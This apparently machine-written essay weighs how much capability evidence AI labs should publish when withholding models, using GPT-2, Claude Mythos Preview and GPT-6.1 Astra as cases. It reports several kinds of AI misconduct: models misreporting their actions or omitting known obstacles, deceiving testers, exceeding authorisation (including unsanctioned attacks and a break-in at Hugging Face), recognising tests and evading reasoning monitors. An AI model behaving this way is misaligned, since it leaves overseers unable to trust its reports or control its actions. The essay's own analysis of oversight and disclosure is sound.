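# How much capability evidence an AI lab should publish when it withholds a model

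## What it means to justify withholding a model

AI companies, or labs, normally release the models they finish, either as a paid service or as files anyone can download. Occasionally a lab makes a withholding decision, which means it chooses not to make a finished model generally available. It may keep the model from all outsiders or let only selected partners use it. OpenAI withheld its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. When a lab withholds a model, outsiders have only the capability evidence it offers to help them decide whether to believe its reasons. Capability evidence is anything that helps show what the model can do, from a test score to a chance to use it.

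When a lab releases a model, outsiders can test it themselves instead of relying on the lab. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis on how AI researchers share their work, describes the field's custom of uploading the model along with the paper, which lets other scientists verify that it performs as described. A model that a lab sells over the internet is less open, but customers and critics can still test it and publish what they find. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By the end of that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) compares this with the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra, for which the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of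 its own tests and its assurance that further work on the same base model would be safe.

Critics may also suspect a lab that withholds a model of exaggerating its dangers, because a model that looks dangerous also looks powerful. They usually suspect the opposite of a lab with a product to sell, which gains by making it look safe. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) notes that companies volunteer system cards, the documents that describe a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and argues that a frightening one may be the best advertising they can get. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that Anthropic published claims about Mythos Preview without the model in order to build excitement before a stock-market listing. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus traces a routine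 of "scare, hype, release" back to GPT-2. Critics whose views appear in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) make a related political charge, that talk of threats to humanity draws attention away from the harm the companies already do.

These motives are real, but some of them favor release, because withholding a model loses sales. Jackson noted that some users promised to switch to Anthropic after OpenAI's announcement, and investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, treats Anthropic's restraint as evidence of seriousness. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, would almost entirely discount what AI companies claim about their own models. That is an understandable default, but it dismisses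 true warnings as readily as false ones. Guessing at motives can't show whether a warning is true, so it has to be judged on the evidence.

Ordinary standards for product claims don't quite fit either. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency for communications policy, makes developers responsible for proving that the systems they put "out into the world" perform as claimed. A withheld model hasn't been put out into the world, but the lab may still be asking governments, banks and software makers to act on its description of the model.

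### Two grounds for withholding

Labs have given two kinds of reason for withholding a model. The first is that people could misuse it to do harm. Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview that the skills that let the model find and fix software flaws also let it exploit them. The second is that the model is unreliable and may behave badly even when its user means well. OpenAI gave this reason for GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in a statement carried by NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). According to Jackson, the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task.

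A misuse claim is a claim about uplift, the extra ability to do something harmful that a person gains from a model or a publication. A model that repeats what a search engine already turns up gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a way to run code on someone else's machine and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. This suggests uplift, but to measure it, a lab would have to compare people who have the model with similar people who have only the older tools.

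Misuse and reliability concerns call for different evidence. Evidence about misuse should show the most that a determined person could get out of the model. The result depends on elicitation, the prompts, tools and training that testers use to bring out the model's full ability, and weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Evidence about reliability should show how often the model deceived someone or overstepped, in what circumstances, and whether the testers had provoked it.

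Withholding a model for fear of misuse also differs from withholding it for unreliability in how risky the evidence is to publish. Evidence about misuse can be an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information, since an account of how a model broke into a computer may help someone else break into one. Evidence of unreliability, such as an account of a model misleading its user, is usually much less useful to an attacker, unless the model's misconduct was itself a cyberattack. So a lab that withholds a model for unreliability has a weaker excuse for saying little about it. The lab also has more to explain, because the model may still be running inside the company, and Jackson counts OpenAI's repeated failures to contain its internal models among the reasons not to trust OpenAI blindly.

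Claims that a model could be misused are much easier to test when they name a specific ability. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI, which withheld GPT-2 as a general precaution because it did not know what effects the model might have, with Anthropic, which was worried about a specific ability. Outsiders can ask for proof that a model finds software flaws, but it is hard to say what would prove or disprove an unspecified worry.

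Even good proof that a model has a capability does not fully justify withholding it. AISI, which had early access to Mythos Preview, found that it succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 percent of the time, but against targets with almost no defences. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to a forward scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper, in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. The result is strong evidence of skill, but weaker evidence of how the model would perform against a well-defended bank. The justification also depends on whether withholding the model helps. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, observed that another group may well develop and release the same thing anyway, though a delay can still be worthwhile if defenders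 use the time.

### Full withholding and limited release

OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partner organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited its use to cybersecurity work. A lab can also release a model but withhold some of its capabilities. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI would sell GPT-6 Astra widely while keeping its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

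Limited release improves the evidence because people outside the lab have used the model and could contradict a plainly false claim. But the lab picks those people and sets the terms of their access. Some also have their own reasons to sound alarmed. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that corporate security chiefs and security vendors have a "rational incentive" to stress severe consequences. A partner list also leaves out relevant experts. Schneier on Security argues that fifty companies, however well chosen, cannot replace the wider research community, and names specialists in medical devices and industrial control systems among those who should have access.

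### A ladder of disclosure

Whittlestone and Ovadya split any release into its content, timing and distribution. The ladder below orders the content. Higher rungs give readers more to check, but they usually also give more help to anyone who wants to misuse the information.

| Rung | What a reader can check | What a misuser could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A bare statement | Almost nothing, except whether the lab later contradicts itself | That a lab believes the capability is within reach |
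| 2. A statement that the model crossed a threshold | Whether the claim fits the lab's published definition of that threshold | Which broad kind of harm such a model could assist |
| 3. Aggregate scores | How far the model outdoes earlier ones on the same test | Which tasks are worth trying with a similar model |
| 4. Test methods and elicitation | Whether the test measures what the lab says it does | How to get more out of a model already to hand |
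| 5. Worked examples and transcripts | What the model did at each step, and how much people helped | A line of attack to copy or adapt |
| 6. Artefacts such as working exploits | Whether the thing works, by running it | A finished tool for use on any unprotected target |
| 7. Access to the model | Claims of the reader's own choosing, including ones the lab never tested | The capability itself, less whatever the safeguards block |

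"Didn't quite meet the bar", taken alone, is on the bottom rung. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model it did release, is an example of rung 2. OpenAI announced that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and explained that this means the model can, with the right tools and access, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This tells readers what OpenAI is claiming but not how it reached that conclusion.

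Carlini and colleagues published much more evidence. They reported that Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had produced two working exploits from flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. They also described how they ran the model on a program's source code in a container cut off from the internet, with a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They pointed separate copies at different files and used a final copy to filter out trivial reports. A sceptic can try that procedure on a public model to see how much of the result comes from the procedure, but an attacker can try it too.

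They gave full worked examples for a few flaws that maintainers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, whose faulty logic they explained step by step. More than 99 percent of what they had found was still unpatched, so they described some of those flaws only in the abstract, and admitted that this made some claims "difficult to verify". The danger of a disclosure therefore depends on which flaw it describes as well as how much detail it gives. A working exploit for a flaw that everyone has patched is less useful to a criminal than one precise paragraph about an unpatched flaw.

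A worked example can mislead readers, and is poor evidence, when the lab doesn't publish how it elicited the behavior. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described the model persuading a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha (a puzzle meant to keep out machines) by pretending to have a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari retold the story on television as an example of a machine thinking up a deception. Quanta Magazine later found in the transcripts that the evaluators had told the model to hire a human, given it a TaskRabbit account and a false name, and nudged it when it lost track of the task. The system card had left this out. The model did come up with the lie itself, but readers needed the prompts to learn that the plan wasn't its own.

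Such gaps are common even when labs intend to inform readers. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 16 public documents and other releases by 12 model makers, and found that a reader could validate only 21 percent of them from the material released with them. The most common faults were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and no access to the test setting. A score published alone is weak evidence for the same reason. In a note to the results table on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic warns that each lab's scores on one benchmark, CyScenarioBench, come from different tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable across labs.

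### Who reads the evidence

Readers of a published document want different things from it. Most of the public cannot judge an exploit and have no use for one, so they need a verdict from someone they have reason to trust. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes evaluation as a "second voice" on whether a lab's claims are sound, and complains that a government testing regime conducted out of public view fails to provide one. Scientists want an intermediate level of detail, enough to find the mistake in a test or repeat it on another model, and for many questions they want access to the model itself.

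Governments sometimes have to make decisions within days. Scientific American reported that shortly after the Mythos announcement, German banks were consulting the authorities about the risks, and the Bank of England said that testing of AI risks had intensified. Officials need evidence detailed enough to act on, but they can receive it in confidence. Defenders, the people who maintain and protect software, have the narrowest and most urgent need. A maintainer wants the full details of the flaw in their own code before anyone else sees them, and doesn't need to judge whether Anthropic exaggerates.

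Rivals read to learn what is possible and how the lab did it, and a published method may save them months of work. Attackers are the only readers who don't need convincing, because they can try a technique and see whether it works. A description with too little detail to persuade a scientist may still be enough for them.

### Four views on how much to publish

Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that people who disagree about openness mostly share the same values but have different expectations about how likely misuse is, how much secrecy would concentrate power in a few labs, whether restriction slows anyone down, and how soon far more dangerous systems will arrive.

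One view is that a lab that withholds a model should publish enough of its methods and examples for outsiders to check its claim, because people have little reason to believe a warning that nobody can check. The opposite view is that the lab should publish little, since the details that persuade a sceptic also help attackers and rivals, and the lab cannot take them back. A third view is that the lab should give independent reviewers full access to the model and the evidence, and give the public a summary of their conclusions. A fourth is that the lab can use cryptography and related methods to prove a claim without publishing the details, or to commit now to evidence it will reveal later.

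## What labs have published when they held models back

Labs have published very different amounts about the models they held back. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages until anyone could download the full model. Anthropic published more than 240 pages about Claude Mythos Preview and gave selected organisations access to the model. OpenAI explained the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in interviews and a short statement.

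### GPT-2 (2019)

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, in a post titled *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. The model continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI had trained it on about eight million web pages and made it in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI released the smallest version, the code to run it and a technical paper. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code.

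Readers still got several kinds of evidence. The paper explained the model's design and reported that the largest version had beaten the best earlier results on seven of eight standard tests of predicting text, without training on material from those tests. The announcement included sample passages, the best known of which was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. OpenAI noted that this sample took ten tries, and estimated that the model wrote something reasonable about half the time on subjects its training data covered well. Readers could use those two numbers to allow for how the samples had been selected. Anyone could also run the smallest version and see what a weaker version of the withheld model did.

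OpenAI's evidence about harm was much thinner. It listed possible malicious uses, such as producing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, and automating abuse, spam and phishing. It had not compared propagandists using GPT-2 with propagandists writing without it, so it had no measurement of uplift. OpenAI called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to return to the subject in six months. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

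Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, who worked on machine learning at Caltech and the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and hindering efforts to reproduce its results. Hugh Zhang, in an open letter in the online magazine *The Gradient*, argued that people would be safer if they knew how easily a machine could write convincing text, just as they had learned to distrust photographs once they knew about Photoshop. OpenAI had also briefed journalists before publishing, so many researchers saw headlines about an AI too dangerous to release before they saw the paper.

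OpenAI then released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full 1.5-billion version on 5 November. Between stages it looked for signs of misuse and considered how soon others would publish an equivalent. In May it also published a large collection of text written by all four versions, including the two it was still withholding, which let outsiders work on detecting machine-written text without having the models. Research groups at Cornell, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied the full model before its release.

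Results from outside researchers helped OpenAI decide on the last stage of GPT-2's release. In a Cornell survey, people gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. The small difference suggested that the full model would add little to what a propagandist could already do. But the Middlebury group found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. The company reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse so far.

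After the release, anyone could run GPT-2 and see what it could do, but it was still unclear whether OpenAI had been right to worry. The lack of visible misuse could mean that the danger was never large, or that nine months of caution had given people time to prepare. Outsiders had also trained a comparable model by August, so the delay alone cannot explain the lack of visible misuse.

### Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026)

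Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model. It was the first system card Anthropic had issued for a model it wasn't making generally available. Anthropic withheld the model mainly for its hacking skills, but the chapter on cybersecurity takes up only about seven pages. The assessment of whether the model behaves as its makers intend fills about ninety, and an assessment of the model's own welfare nearly forty. Most of the evidence for the model's hacking skills was in the technical post by Carlini and colleagues.

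Anthropic added in a footnote that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". This policy contains Anthropic's published commitments for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Under it, the company had considered whether Mythos Preview could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, whether the model might act against its makers' intentions, and whether it was automating AI research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It also judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

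The footnote left readers with no threshold to compare Anthropic's decision with. They couldn't work out how capable a model had to be before Anthropic would hold it back, or whether it would treat the next one the same way. When OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", readers could look up what that level meant. Still, Anthropic told readers that its policy hadn't required the decision, when it could easily have let them assume that it had.

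Much of the card is also unflattering to Anthropic, which makes it harder to dismiss as advertising. The company described reckless actions by early versions of the model and problems in its own safety processes. It concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It disclosed that staff had begun using an early version widely on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model on subjects including cyberattacks and loss of human control.

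Anthropic made two corrections to this detailed card a day after publishing it. It removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that actually came from its older model Opus 4.6. It also corrected its summary of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare, to match the group's latest report. Neither correction affected the hacking claim.

#### The evidence for the hacking claim

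Carlini and colleagues gave two comparisons with Anthropic's earlier models. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two. Mythos Preview also gained partial control of the program in 29 further attempts. The test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had since patched. It therefore measures how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, which is a separate skill from finding a new flaw.

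The other comparison used about a thousand open-source projects. The researchers ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data, and graded the worst crash it could cause on a scale of one to five. Level five is a full control-flow hijack, where an attacker decides what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused between 150 and 175 crashes at the lowest level, about 100 at the second, and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest levels and a handful at the third and fourth. It achieved full hijacks of ten separate targets, all fully patched.

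Ten hijacks in about 7,000 runs is a low success rate, but an attacker may need only one, and the older models had none. Carlini and colleagues published results for every level, so readers can see this new ability at the top level as well as the modest gain in ordinary crashes. From the total number of crashes alone, a reader might conclude that the new model was only about twice as good as the old ones.

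By then Mythos Preview was close to the top score on Anthropic's existing tests, so the researchers turned to zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the people responsible for fixing them. Because nobody had found these flaws before, the model couldn't have remembered them from its training data, as it might with a known flaw. Most of the examples were errors in how a program handles memory, which the researchers chose partly because an automatic tool can confirm them and rule out false alarms. The published examples are therefore solid evidence, but they lean towards the flaws that are easiest to verify.

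The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Carlini and colleagues found it in a search of about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but they warned that this figure means little because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. They also described a 16-year-old memory flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, which they did not consider critical and thought would be hard to exploit. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the page that launched its programme for sharing the model, adds that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it.

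The researchers were similarly restrained about a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps one cloud customer's programs apart from another's. They left the product's name out of the post because its maintainers had not yet patched the flaw, and they reported that Mythos Preview had failed to build a working exploit for it. Including costs, failures and low severity ratings makes this evidence more believable, since a lab that only wanted to frighten people would have had little reason to publish them.

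The larger claims were harder to assess. The researchers wrote that they had found thousands more serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, but they withheld details of the unpatched ones, which made up over 99 percent of the total. They published hash commitments for some of these, so that readers could later check that Anthropic already had the underlying documents in April. The few flaws they could describe were not a typical sample, because Anthropic sent the most severe findings to human reviewers first and maintainers had to fix a flaw before its details could be published.

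Mythos Preview thus reached the fifth rung for the patched flaws. For the rest, the public had a count and a promise of details later.

#### Access through Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model itself through Project Glasswing. It named eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

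These partners ran the model on their own code, so they could tell whether it worked and would soon notice if the flaws it reported weren't real. They were less able to judge how dangerous it would be in a criminal's hands, because Anthropic allowed them to use it only for defensive work. They also had some reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, which was giving them free use of its best model.

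Anthropic reported back on 22 May, about halfway through the 90 days, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its roughly 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and judged the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep cyberattacks.

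Outsiders still have to take the partners' total of ten thousand mostly on trust. The figures for open-source software are better evidence, because Anthropic had outside firms check many of the reported flaws. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws, of which it rated 6,202 as high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, reviewed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real and that 1,094 (62.4 percent) were high or critical.

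The model was usually right that a flaw existed but much less reliable about its severity. More than a third of the reviewed findings were false or less severe than the model had estimated. The April post had reported better results, with contractors agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, because the May review covered only findings the model had rated high or critical. If the rest of the 6,202 findings turn out like the ones reviewed, Anthropic expects nearly 3,900 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity. That would confirm the April claim of thousands of serious flaws, but most of the total was still an extrapolation.

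The May figures also help in judging whether holding the model back was useful. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws, of which 75 were known to be patched. The number was low partly because most of the reports were still within the usual 90-day window, and Anthropic thought it had missed some patches that maintainers issued without an announcement. But several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. If finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them, a general release in April would have let attackers use the model to search the same code while maintainers were still working through the backlog. The maintainers' backlog supports restricted access better than the number of flaws alone, because it shows that defenders needed the time.

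#### What the release of comparable models showed

Anthropic also wrote in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected other companies to develop equally capable models soon. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four months later, on 3 September, and planned to give paying ChatGPT users access within days. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of how well models build exploits. Mythos Preview had scored highest on that test in May.

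A competitor with good reason to play down Anthropic's lead reached a similar level and reported it on a shared test, though Anthropic had helped support that test. This makes it hard to argue that Anthropic had invented or greatly inflated the capability. Anthropic also correctly forecast that others would soon catch up.

The release is much weaker evidence about how dangerous Mythos Preview would have been without restrictions. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits and limited the model to defensive tasks such as reviewing code. OpenAI had also trained the model to resist jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's refusals, and to be more cautious with users it had flagged as risky. If nothing terrible follows such a model's release, its safeguards may have worked, or the original fears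 may have been too great. Ordinary users can't test which explanation is right because OpenAI has blocked the capabilities they would need to try.

It does show that "too dangerous to release" was partly a judgement about safeguards, which can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic has moved in the same direction but kept some restrictions. On 6 October it announced that members of Project Glasswing would move to an expanded programme with three tiers of access. Qualifying security professionals can apply to the programme to use advanced cyber capabilities with fewer automatic blocks. The models available include Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to the model Anthropic withheld in April.

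### GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026)

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the model on 28 September. According to OpenAI's Saachi Jain, it had not met the company's standard for staying within the scope of its task, acting only with authorisation, and reporting accurately on what it had done. These behaviours matter most in a model meant to work alone for long periods, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to improve most in handling tasks without human help.

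Press accounts differ in how serious they make the model's behavior sound. *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues* (Kitson, 2026), which draws on Jain's interview with the BBC, reports that the model occasionally misled users about its activities or acted without approval. Gangwar, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that it ignored instructions and tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model fell short of safety standards. Falsely telling a user that a job is finished may just be carelessness, but trying to mislead testers is more serious because their tests are supposed to catch other problems. The model may have done both, but readers would need transcripts and test results to know how often it did each.

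Experts who commented the next day mostly approved of the decision and wanted to know more about it. The Science Media Centre, a British press office, collected comments for journalists in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, and two of them concern the evidence. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that OpenAI had not publicly stated what it meant by scope and authorisation. He welcomed the cancellation but asked for independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that nobody could tell from the public information how likely GPT-6.1 Astra would have been to hurt anyone.

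Baronchelli's point is more damaging to OpenAI. An undefined term can be clarified in a sentence, and he and Barez understood the terms in much the same way. But "occasionally" could describe brakes that fail once in ten journeys or once in a million, which are different problems. Without a rate, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was commendably strict about a small defect or came close to selling something reckless.

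This puts the case on the lowest rung of the ladder. Jain named the ways in which the model had failed, which is more than saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", but the second rung requires a published threshold.

#### What OpenAI had published about the model before it

OpenAI already had ways to measure these failings. On 3 September, less than four weeks before the cancellation, it published results for GPT-6 Astra on much the same questions. One test followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It gave a model a difficult or impossible task to see whether it would exceed its permissions. OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's product safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks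 from inside the company, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users about coding work, and behavior in realistic workplaces. It includes evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The public would have learned a good deal about GPT-6.1 Astra from a few results of the same tests. Publishing them would have carried little risk, since knowing how often a model oversteps doesn't help anyone attack a computer.

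OpenAI had a reasonable excuse for not writing a full system card. Labs usually write them for models that people are about to use, and OpenAI had just decided that nobody outside the company would use this one. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, by contrast, covered a model that dozens of organisations were about to run. If critics demanded hundreds of pages for every cancelled release, labs might stop announcing cancellations. But a table of results would have been much less work, and OpenAI had already decided to speak to the press.

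OpenAI's numbers alone wouldn't have settled the matter either. Its perfect result for GPT-6 Astra came from a single type of test, and AISI's finding about the model's unsanctioned attacks conflicted with it. The public could see that conflict because OpenAI had published a specific result and a government body had also tested the model. Barez also argued that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily fix the underlying cause, so he wanted evidence that any improvement held up elsewhere.

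#### The November documents

OpenAI returned to these subjects in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. The card covers the next models OpenAI released, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, and has a section on "blocker deception". According to Mowshowitz (2026), who goes through the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

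OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misreported its actions, yet seven weeks later it released a model with a similar problem, which was in one respect less candid in its reports than GPT-6 Astra. The decisions may well be consistent, since leaving out an obstacle is milder than lying about an action, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have done far worse. Readers would need results for the cancelled and released models on the same test to see how much misreporting OpenAI will accept, but the main findings compare the released model with GPT-6 Astra instead.

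Later tests are also harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Mowshowitz thinks such evaluations will become more misleading over time, in which case scores could stay stable while behaviour gets worse. Anyone comparing models across several months would need to know the test conditions as well as the scores.

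OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November, explains how the company now controls models from training to release. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra during that pause. Describing the review process helps outsiders judge whether OpenAI makes these decisions carefully, which was part of what Barez had asked for. They would also need the results that the reviewers saw to judge whether OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

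### The three cases compared

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for withholding | Misuse: fake news, impersonation, spam | Misuse: finding and exploiting software flaws | Unreliability: exceeding its authorisation and misreporting its actions |
| Rung reached | 5 at the announcement, with the smallest version public; 7 for everyone after nine months | 5 for patched flaws; 7 for selected partners | 1, with the types of failure named |
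| Outside testing | Four research groups studied the full model before its release | Government bodies, about 50 partner organisations and independent security firms | Press accounts describe OpenAI's internal tests |
| Later confirmation | Public release confirmed the capability; OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse | Reviewers confirmed 1,587 of 1,752 findings as real; GPT-6 Astra later showed similar skill; the danger of unrestricted release remains untested | The public never received the model; OpenAI's main findings on GPT-6.2 compare it with GPT-6 Astra |

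## The case for publishing enough that outsiders can check

People act on a lab's warnings long before anyone can confirm them. Within days of the Mythos Preview announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about cyber risk, as Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Mythos #2*. A bank that spends more on patching has less to spend on other things. A legislature that restricts a kind of model because of one company's warning restricts everyone who builds or uses such models. If the warning is wrong, these people are harmed, and they can find out only if the lab has published a claim specific enough to be proved false. "Our model is dangerous" is too vague for that, but outsiders can check a claim that a particular line of OpenBSD's code lets an attacker crash the machine, because anyone can read the code.

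Defenders also need capability evidence to set their budgets. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, points out that Anthropic's list price for Mythos Preview was five times the price of Opus 4.6. A company deciding whether to pay it needs to know how many more real flaws the model finds and how much staff time false ones will waste. In June, flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) advised readers to defer any strategy, purchasing or risk decision that rested on the Mythos claim until 6 July, when Anthropic's promised report was due. That advice is sensible if the claim is exaggerated, but if the claim is true, defenders who follow it lose weeks they may badly need.

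Schneier on Security also objects on democratic grounds that a private company was deciding alone which critical infrastructure to defend first. Governments sometimes legislate on secret evidence, for example about espionage or nuclear weapons, so secrecy alone doesn't discredit a warning. But officials who rely on an intelligence agency can question its staff and ask for its files. A company that publishes little asks the public for similar trust while it has a product to sell.

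### What silence tells an audience

Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed when an audience should treat silence as a bad sign. Economists now call this finding the unravelling result. Suppose sellers' goods range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and each seller can prove its score for free but cannot fake a better one. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 50, so sellers above 50 would gain by proving their scores. The sellers still silent would then average 25, so those above 25 would gain by proving theirs too. This continues until only the very worst sellers have no reason to speak, and buyers can safely take silence to mean that a seller has nothing to show.

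Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added a cost to disclosing, such as the help it gives competitors. If proving a score costs the equivalent of 10 points, every seller below 20 stays silent, because buyers assume a silent seller is worth 10 and a seller below 20 would have less than 10 left after subtracting the cost. If the cost is 30 points, everyone below 60 stays silent. Buyers still think less of silent sellers, but some of those sellers have quite good products.

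Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) considered an audience that cannot tell whether the evidence exists. Suppose sellers' quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and half the sellers, whether good or bad, have no proof of their score. A seller with proof of a low score can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them. Sellers who could prove a score below about 41 keep quiet, and buyers value a silent seller at about 41, not much below the overall average of 50.

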